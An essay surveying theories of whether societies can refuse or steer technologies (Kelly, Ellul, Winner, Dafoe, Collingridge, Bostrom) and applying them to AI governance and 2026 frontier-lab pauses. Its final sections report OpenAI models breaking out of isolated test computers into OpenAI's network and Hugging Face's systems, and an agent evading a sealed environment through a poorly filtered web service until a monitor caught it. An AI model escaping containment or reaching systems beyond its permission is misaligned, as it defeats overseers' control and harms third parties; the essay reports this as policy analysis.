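Kelly mentions that the refrigerant Freon damaged the ozone layer. Oddly, he does not mention that nearly every government then agreed to give up that kind of chemical. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists these chemicals only as a plausible case that the group has not investigated, but the agreement is probably the best example of a successful global ban.

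Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the late 1920s as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants, and companies later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since joined it. A January 2023 United Nations assessment found that countries had phased out almost 99 per cent of the banned substances.

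A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. DuPont, the largest, had fought regulation for years, but it came to support international limits and stood to make money from the substitutes. Customers wanted refrigeration and hairspray and did not care which chemical was used. Violators risked discovery because instruments can detect the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal production, and emissions fell again.

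The treaty also reduced the incentive to stay out. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, so a country that refused to join would have lost customers rather than gained them from members. Richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

Societies can refuse one version of a technology and correct the next as part of the same policy. Many of the substitutes for CFCs, called HFCs, don't damage ozone but trap a great deal of heat, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those back as well. This was much easier than dealing with CFCs because governments already had a treaty, a fund and a list of manufacturers.

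### Cloned and edited children

Kelly listed cloning among the technologies he thought people should release and learn to guide. Scottish scientists produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996. Thirty years later, nobody is known to have cloned a person. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, however, and the same method might work in humans after many failed pregnancies.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui has already broken the rule against heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with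 an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

This refusal depends much less on equipment than the nuclear one does. Many laboratories can edit an embryo, and the pregnancy would look like any other. He's work became public because he wanted credit for it, and a more discreet doctor might have escaped notice. The ban has mostly held because few people have had a strong reason to break it. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and nobody knows how to reliably make a child cleverer or stronger by changing a few genes. A doctor who edits an embryo also risks prison and a ruined career.

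Those incentives could change. In 2025 an American start-up said it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing, which it wanted to prove safe before anyone used it. If editing became safe and parents could buy a clear advantage for their children, governments would find the ban far harder to enforce. The few cases so far, He Jiankui's three patients, are therefore weak evidence either that heritable editing is inevitable or that people would refuse something they really wanted.

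### When competition takes the choice away

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed in 2015 that competition decides when people can refuse a technology. He wanted to explain why scholars who study a single invention tend to find human choices, while those who study whole centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon but can't explain why. Dafoe explains the long-term trends as the result of competition for wealth and military power.

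A group can decline a technology for as long as it likes if nobody else gains an advantage by adopting it. If a rival adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the rival can undersell the group, take its land or force it to change. Over time, the societies that remain are mostly those that adopted useful technologies, whatever their members would have preferred. Dafoe writes that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Whole societies face the same pressure as the mill owner who had to buy the faster loom.

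Dafoe's main example is Japan. After 1600 the Tokugawa shoguns brought gunmaking under central control and, by Dafoe's account, paid gunmakers not to work until the country had forgotten how to make firearms. This is exaggerated, since local lords kept guns and farmers used them against wild boar, but Japan did stop developing them. In 1853 the American officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind and cannon that could bombard the shore. He gave the Japanese white flags to wave when they wanted the firing to stop. Fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

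Japan's choice lasted for more than two centuries, until stronger countries would no longer allow it. The sea helped, because a country on the plains of central Asia would have faced well-armed neighbours much sooner.

Statistical evidence also supports part of Dafoe's account, the idea that competition speeds adoption. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined about 200 years of data and found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more rivals. This does not show that countries that hold out are bound to give way.

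Most governments see the danger coming and buy weapons before they can be conquered, which makes the theory hard to test in any one case. A general who orders new missiles because he fears invasion looks much like one who orders them because he admires them. Dafoe concedes that a critic could attribute such decisions to an ideology of military greatness rather than to competition itself.

Dafoe's theory is still useful for predicting where restraint will be difficult. CFCs gave a country little advantage once substitutes were available, and the trade rules put holdouts at a disadvantage. It would take about twenty years before a gene-edited child could help a country compete. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Dafoe, because they offer an obvious military advantage, yet most countries have done without them. He can reply that alliances protected many of those countries from the usual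 penalty for going without, and he himself says that military competition has declined greatly in modern times. If so, people can weaken competitive pressure through agreements, and how much technology they can refuse depends partly on politics.

### Foreseeing harm and correcting it

Kelly would rather correct a technology in use than refuse it in advance. The British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty with this approach in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology's harms are hard to foresee when it is new and hard to correct once it is widely used, a problem scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. Hughes's concept of momentum also describes how established technologies become hard to change, but Collingridge was asking when people know enough to use the freedom they have to change them.

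Kelly accepts the first half. He points out that early telephone advertisements suggested using the device to send invitations and shop orders, and none mentioned having a conversation. He also retells a story that Orville Wright heard from a missionary in China, who had shown local farmers how fast they could cut grain with a scythe. The next morning they demanded that he destroy it, because a thief could use it to steal a whole field in one night. The story is third-hand, but people do reject useful things for reasons like this.

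Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies for which mistakes would do little harm, be discovered quickly and be easy to reverse. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Kelly's five proactions cover discovering and reversing mistakes. They are less helpful when a technology is hard to reverse from the start, because people who monitor it more closely only learn sooner about harm they can't undo.

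Leaded petrol is a good test, since Kelly approves of the rules against it. American drivers first bought it in 1923. Several workers who handled the additive died the next year, and in 1925 public health experts warned a government conference that exhaust fumes could slowly poison whole cities. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The correction took 98 years, and lack of foresight was not the main reason, since some experts had seen the danger almost immediately. But the companies that profited from lead also paid for much of the research on it. Collingridge's dilemma therefore understates the problem in one way, because early knowledge doesn't help if the people who have it don't make the decisions.

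CFCs show how long a technology's harm can last even when governments act quickly. The treaty came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, but the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades. According to the 2023 assessment, the hole over Antarctica is expected to close in about 2066. Because CFCs don't multiply, the amount in the air could only fall once factories stopped making them.

Closing the factory may not be enough to stop a technology that copies itself. Kelly concedes that "once copies are released they are hard to take back". The period in Collingridge's dilemma when a technology is easy to control may, for this kind of technology, end on the day of release, so Kelly's advice to start early makes sense for laboratory work but not for release.

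In an early case of this kind, biologists paused their own work. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Biologists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume under safety rules, which included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The rules were relaxed as scientists learned that most of the work was safe. The pause had given them time to find a way to learn from mistakes without letting modified organisms escape. Because it lasted less than a year, Kelly's chart would have shown it as another ban that failed quickly if a government had ordered it.

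Refusing a technology can also prevent people from learning whether it is safe. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say the technology has not been shown to be safe, but AI Impacts points out that nobody can show this while the experiments are blocked. The Asilomar scientists avoided this problem because they could run small experiments and stop them. This may not work for cooling the planet, because a trial small enough to be harmless may reveal little about the effect on the monsoon.

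The spread of something that copies itself can sometimes be reversed. Smallpox had spread from person to person for many centuries when the World Health Organization began an intensive campaign against it in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The campaign had an effective vaccine, villagers could recognize the symptoms from a picture, and the virus had no animal hosts. A campaign against an engineered gene that had spread through wild plants would not have these advantages.

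## What each view implies for directing advanced AI

The biologists who met at Asilomar had to keep modified bacteria inside the laboratory and get colleagues elsewhere to follow the same rules. People who want to direct advanced AI face two similar problems. One is whether developers can control how a given AI system behaves, which researchers usually call alignment. The other is whether anyone can control the course of AI development, including what companies build, how fast they build it and who benefits.

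Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, competition could still push owners to hand over more decisions than any of them would like. A government could keep AI development slow and orderly while developers still had no idea why their systems sometimes deceive people. But controlling the pace makes alignment easier, because it gives developers more time to find out how their systems work.

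### What Ellul, Winner and Kelly imply

Ellul and Winner wrote mainly about the course of development, though Winner did ask what would stop one of Minsky's evolving programs from doing harm. Kelly wrote about both problems. Ellul and Winner published their main works decades before ChatGPT, so their columns in this table are inferences from what they wrote about technology in general. Kelly's column comes from what he wrote about AI and other technologies that can copy themselves.

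| What people can decide about AI | Ellul (inferred) | Winner (inferred) | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether anyone builds it** | Hardly at all, unless enough people refuse together. | They can refuse particular systems, if they decide before they depend on them. | They can't. Somebody will build artificial minds. |
| **When** | Rivals set the pace. | They can delay a system and use the time to learn. | They have a little control, and should start early. |
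| **In what form** | Engineers choose, but only among efficient designs. | They have a real choice, if the people affected get a say. | They have a great deal of control. |
| **For whose purposes** | People come to want whatever AI does well. | Large organizations decide, unless public institutions change. | Users can find each system a job that suits it. |

Ellul's work gives a reason to doubt that technical safety work restrains AI. Safety work could become another of what he calls techniques of the second degree, which people come to depend on. Suppose a bank uses one AI system to approve loans and another to catch the first one's mistakes. With that check in place, the bank can reasonably approve larger loans, and soon it can't do without either system.

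Something like this has happened. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions. This helped produce ChatGPT, which drew far more money and talent into the field.

Not all safety work makes a model easier to release. A filter that blocks dangerous answers may allow a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept back, but a test that a model must pass before release can keep it off the market if somebody is willing to act on the result. The test would then have stopped a release, even if Ellul could call it one more technique.

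Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, draws a bleaker conclusion from Ellul. Heystee thinks people who warn about rogue AI make three mistakes. They look for a particular machine that might escape, assume that people can still redirect AI development, and place the loss of control in the future. In Heystee's view, society already serves efficiency instead of purposes that people chose, and calls for a pause will fail because the social forces behind AI "do not listen to such calls". Heystee's inference is more fatalistic than Ellul's own foreword, which left room for a mass refusal.

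Heystee supports it with Ellul's claim that nuclear energy could not have developed without the bomb. But the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test. The military paid for that research as part of the bomb project, but building the weapon was not physically necessary, and Canada and Japan have run nuclear plants for decades without building a bomb.

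Winner's work suggests paying more attention to the organizations that use AI. A hospital with a diagnostic system might start recording only the symptoms the system can process, much as American examiners dropped writing from their tests to suit their computers. One of Winner's rules for choosing technology favours systems that nonexperts can understand. Large language models do badly on this rule because even their makers only partly understand them. A hospital could still follow his other advice by letting nurses and patients help decide how it uses the system, and by making sure the hospital can operate without it.

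The hospital could also disconnect the system for a week each year, keeping it on standby for emergencies, to find out which skills its doctors had lost. This would be a fairly cheap form of Winner's epistemological Luddism. It works only while the hospital employs enough doctors to work without the system, so managers would have to plan for it before cutting any jobs.

Kelly's advice to release AI early, train it in good values and correct it in use suits a model that stays on its maker's computers, because the maker can retrain or withdraw it. Once a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are published for anyone to download, the maker can't recall the copies, and users can train the good values out of them. But publishing the weights also spreads control among many people, which is one of Kelly's marks of a convivial technology. His principles therefore conflict on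 whether an AI company should publish them.

### The hopeful case for going faster

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023 and named Kelly among its "patron saints". He described markets and invention as a "techno-capital machine" that would produce ever more intelligence and energy, and he thought that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) points out that Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but allows for only one path to prosperity. He also spends much of the manifesto attacking regulators and pessimists, which suggests he does not think progress is certain.

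The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, are much less worried about their opponents. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will reach the valley floor. Part of their evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same invention independently.

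Barnett and colleagues have a better argument about which technologies people can give up. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price, and they could forgo human cloning because it would take decades to give any country an advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can't forgo a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage. AI could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, so a country that declined to use it would soon fall far behind.

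They also think that AI which replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI which helps them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. This argument is persuasive for jobs in which customers care only about the result, but less so for judges or priests, because many people would object to a machine in those roles even if it gave excellent judgements or sermons.

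Their conditional claim is far more plausible than the essay's title. They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a decisive technology, which leaves its timing and much of its form undecided. One of their examples has a similar weakness. They estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, only two years after enough computing power became available, around 2020. But they infer how much computing power was available from the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA, which depended on how many chips people chose to buy.

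The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Someone can consistently believe that something is certain to happen and want it to happen sooner. But one of the main benefits Barnett and colleagues promise is medical cures for people alive today, who will benefit only if the cures come in time. Their case for joining them therefore assumes that people can change when the technology arrives. Anyone who thinks the world needs longer to prepare can make the same assumption and argue for slowing down.

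A reader who largely accepts Mechanize's determinism may still doubt that the result will be good. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller agrees that technology largely shapes societies but complains that Mechanize spends only a paragraph and a half on the benefits of full automation and gives no evidence for them.

Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, attacks the determinism. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. As counterexamples, Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and that governments subsidized renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. He also calls Mechanize's theory unfalsifiable, because its supporters can say that any technology people gave up wasn't decisive. That is a good objection to the general rule but a weaker one to the prediction about AI, since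 Mechanize has said in advance that AI is decisive.

Drago wants engineers to build AI that makes workers more valuable. He expects a large market for it, because people will pay to keep their jobs, but he thinks the market has to develop while ordinary people still have wages to spend. However, a tool that helps an accountant all day can also record how accountants work, and its maker could use the records to train a replacement.

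### Losing influence without a takeover

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner, makes the argument closest to Ellul's today. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean a combination of money, state power and technology that cuts people off from nature, their home places and religion. He draws on Ellul and, like him, is a Christian. He raises the possibility that something spiritual and hostile is entering the world through AI.

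Readers who don't share Kingsnorth's faith can still accept much of his complaint, because it doesn't depend on AI going wrong. An AI companion that is always kind and never tired gives a lonely person less reason to visit a neighbour, so the neighbour gets fewer visits too. Kingsnorth recommends a kind of asceticism, in which people decide which technologies to refuse and keep to that decision. This could protect a household or a monastery, but it leaves AI companies free to build what they like.

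Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach an equally frightening conclusion without religion, and they explain how it could happen. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because economies, states and cultures can't function without human work and thought.
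3. As AI takes over that work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where companies or governments already profit from harming people, AI helps them to do it more effectively.
5. Losses spread. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, and so weaken the laws that protected them.
6. In the end people can't command resources or change what happens, and they may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

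The second step is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies grow and deliver coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. Governments also need people to pay taxes and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have had a limit, since one that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

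States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and often listen to them less. But Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. This suggests countries could preserve their citizens' influence by securing it before the money arrives.

Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could shift the problem from the economy to the state. People could still buy things, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and building faster and more representative democratic processes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and that people have more reason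 to get around a restriction the more wealth it costs.

Kulveit and colleagues' theory closely resembles Winner's account of reverse adaptation, in which organizations gain power over their regulators and over what the public wants. But Winner worried mostly that people would come to depend on large systems, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that the systems will stop depending on people. In the systems Winner described, power-station workers could at least go on strike, but if AI ran the power station, they would have no labor to withhold.

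This also explains why alignment is not enough. Suppose every company has an AI system that faithfully does what its managers ask. Managers at each company may ask it to replace more staff because their competitors are doing so, under the sort of pressure Dafoe described. Employees as a group would then lose most of their bargaining power, even though every AI system had done what it was asked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe are still deterministic, and cites Winner to explain the term. He complains that they describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without real opposition. He expects people to organize against AI, countries to respond in different ways, and conflict to break out before the technology is fully in place.

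He is right that unemployed lawyers and programmers will probably resist. He is less fair in implying that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about resistance, since they discuss several forms of it and argue that some would backfire. The disagreement is mainly about timing. A strike or mass protest works best while employers and governments still need the people who take part, so early opposition could succeed where the same opposition ten years later would fail.

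Kulveit doesn't think the outcome is inevitable either. Replying to Mechanize in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he wrote that complete determinism ignores the chance that humanity will learn to act more deliberately. He argued that a civilization that learned to do so could choose its path through the possible technologies.

### Changing the order

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which he discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that if research doesn't effectively stop, people will sooner or later gain every important basic capability that technology can provide. The conjecture has no date, so it is nearly impossible to refute, like Kelly's claims about the long term. But it also leaves open how fast each technology arrives and which comes first, and Bostrom is hopeful that people can influence both.

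Bostrom thinks the order in which technologies arrive could decide whether humanity survives. He proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, researchers could develop better vaccines and air filters before anyone has tools that make it easy to design a new virus.

One of his examples compares superintelligent AI with advanced nanotechnology. Suppose that each would bring a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if it arrived first, and that a safe superintelligence would then make nanotechnology safe too. If nanotechnology comes first and does nothing to make AI safer, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 80 per cent. The figures are invented, but the example illustrates how people could improve their chances without giving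 up either technology for ever.

The answer depends on the assumptions. If nanotechnology came first and researchers used the extra years to cut the risk from AI to 5 per cent, the chance of surviving both would rise to 76 per cent, removing most of the advantage of developing AI first. Bostrom wanted researchers to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone built one.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies protect people. The training method that helped to produce ChatGPT began partly as safety research, and a program that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Changing the order works best when a technology, such as a vaccine, is much more useful for defence than for attack. Somebody also has to fund protective technology early, because companies can make little profit by protecting people from a danger that doesn't yet exist.

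### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI will follow its own course. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI, as they have of electricity and the internet, both of which changed the world enormously. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that a powerful technology's effects come from its complicated interactions with people, so nobody can predict those effects from the technology alone.

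*AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method from turning it into products and from getting people to use those products. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of software. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. At first, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Later, people change how they work to take full advantage of it. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. If AI spreads the same way, institutions will have time to adapt.

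Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, they expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. A company can supervise a system without checking every decision, by auditing a sample, limiting which files the system may open, and installing the equivalent of a circuit breaker.

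Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to answer the objection that competition will push companies to drop these precautions. Cruise lost its permit in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner later gave up the robotaxi business, while its more careful rival Waymo expanded. This is good evidence that safety can help a company compete when an accident is visible and regulators know whom to blame. The example is less informative about gradual disempowerment, where there is no accident and each step looks like good management.

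Other critics think the word "normal" is misleading. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay by oliviahelens, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan seems to expect that, within a few decades, AI systems will be able to replace people in much of what they do. If so, he and his opponents disagree more about how much control people will have over AI than about what it will be able to do.

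Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of how fast AI will spread is probably the weakest part of their argument. A firm can start using an AI system over the internet in an afternoon, without moving any machinery, and the system can do some of the adapting itself. A faster spread would leave institutions less time to respond, although it wouldn't show that the outcome was fixed. Showing that nobody can predict the effects of AI doesn't show that anybody controls them, so they need the slow spread, or some substitute for it, to argue for control.

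They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting AI to a few trusted companies, partly because this would concentrate power. But their position isn't a case against all regulation. A legal review in Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws addressing present harms, such as deepfakes and job losses.

### Who gains from talk of inevitability

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that debates about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes in general. If this is right, better measurements of AI systems won't settle these debates, and it becomes important to know whose philosophy lawmakers hear.

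Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about fifteen hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a United States Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Many of the witnesses came from the technology industry. William Dally of NVIDIA told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman of OpenAI contrasted releasing AI step by step with building it in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that Altman left out the option of not building it. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

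Leach concludes that industry witnesses promoted a belief in inevitability and that senators took it up. The hearings show that both groups talked this way, but not who persuaded whom. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got the image from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal may also have been making an ordinary political forecast that Congress wouldn't vote for a pause. As a senator, he was well placed to judge that, but he could also have proposed a pause himself.

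Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same narrowing among people who want very different things. They compare Andreessen's manifesto with texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it, and from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies how AI harms marginalized communities. In their reading, each text describes a future that is fixed unless people adopt the solution it proposes, which makes more modest policies look pointless. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer rules that regulators revise as they see how AI systems work in practice.

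Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison goes too far in one respect, because warning that a disaster will happen unless people act is not determinism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to be able to switch off dangerous AI development, which assumes that people can control it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that they haven't shown how any of these ideas reach policymakers.

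A company can benefit from claiming that a technology is inevitable, even if no senator believes it. Drago points out that few researchers can advance AI and that Mechanize needs to recruit some of them. An engineer who has doubts about replacing everyone's job may feel better about it if they think somebody else would do it anyway. This gives Mechanize a motive for its argument but doesn't make the argument false. Drago also has people to recruit, since he co-founded an AI company.

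Believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. Jedlička uses Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once. AI companies could end up in a similar position. If each is convinced that its rivals will build a dangerous system whatever it does, each has a reason to build the system first, and the race then seems to confirm their belief. Bank runs became rarer once governments insured people's savings, because customers no longer lost anything by waiting. Similarly, an AI company would find it easier to wait if it could check that its rivals were waiting too.

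## Whether AI has been slowed or shaped in practice

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed its next big training run. Neither company could check that its rivals were holding back too. These delays are the most direct evidence on whether AI developers can hold back despite competition, but they come from only two companies over about four months. No law required them, and outsiders know about them mainly because the companies announced them.

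### Refusing a model and refusing AI

The best-known attempt to stop the most advanced AI work came earlier and failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that July. No government imposed a moratorium and no leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he thought the letter missed most of the technical nuance.

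OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is a better test, because the company had written down in advance what it would consider dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and slowed work on the model (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave a second reason for caution. During tests of their hacking skills, some of its models had broken out of their isolated computers and into part of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training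 and moved resources into safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards and preparing the model for release. Ten days later Astra was on sale, with so many users that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

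OpenAI found exactly the danger it had been looking for and delayed the release by a few weeks. Kelly would expect this. Ellul could add that the safeguards made the release possible. But one release shows only that OpenAI preferred to go ahead, not that it was unable to refuse.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) points out that the decision depended on alarms raised inside the company. The decision supports Winner's view that people can refuse a particular system before they come to depend on it. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it had given up one version of the technology and not the technology itself, a distinction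 Kelly illustrates with the iPhone and the telephone.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, includes some of the people most worried about AI. In July, it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers thought people could slow superintelligence down but not prevent it.

### How much time the delays bought

OpenAI's second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September an agent was supposed to be looking up information inside a sealed test environment. It tried to reach a search engine directly and failed, then contacted a public chatbot through a poorly filtered service that translates web addresses. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training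 and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT kept running, so most customers would not have noticed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

Safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason to go slower. Earlier in September, Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by pausing training, because it can use some of the training computers to serve them.

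In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No accident had preceded the delay. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Amodei's announcement doesn't show which of them was right.

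Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what each measure would achieve. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) used the same model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

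| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he assumes that the wait applies to every new model for years. He estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would be much less effective, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the 42 days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods during the delay, and will use them when pretraining starts. Waiting periods have a similar weakness. Gould and Bostock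 point out that researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also cover only when AI arrives. Six weeks spent protecting a model's weights could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as they would have otherwise. But Amodei had argued for pacing as a way to gain time, writing in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and nothing in the table comes close to a delay that long.

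In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks that Amodei is offering to slow to 85, and that the only safe thing is to stop.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right about its effect on Anthropic, but both companies waited for less time than a rival would normally need to overtake them. If a company had knowingly given up its place in the race, that would be evidence against Ellul's claim that rivals set the pace, but none has. In one respect, the delays fit Winner's view better than Ellul's. Winner wanted people to use a delay to learn something, and OpenAI blocked the agent's escape route at two separate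 points before it resumed training.

### From steering the bus to slowing it down

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called AI's progress "inexorable" and said the forces behind it were too powerful to stop. He thought people could still change the order in which they built things, the uses they chose and the details of how AI reached the public. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. His view is very close to Kelly's, with Bostrom's point about order added.

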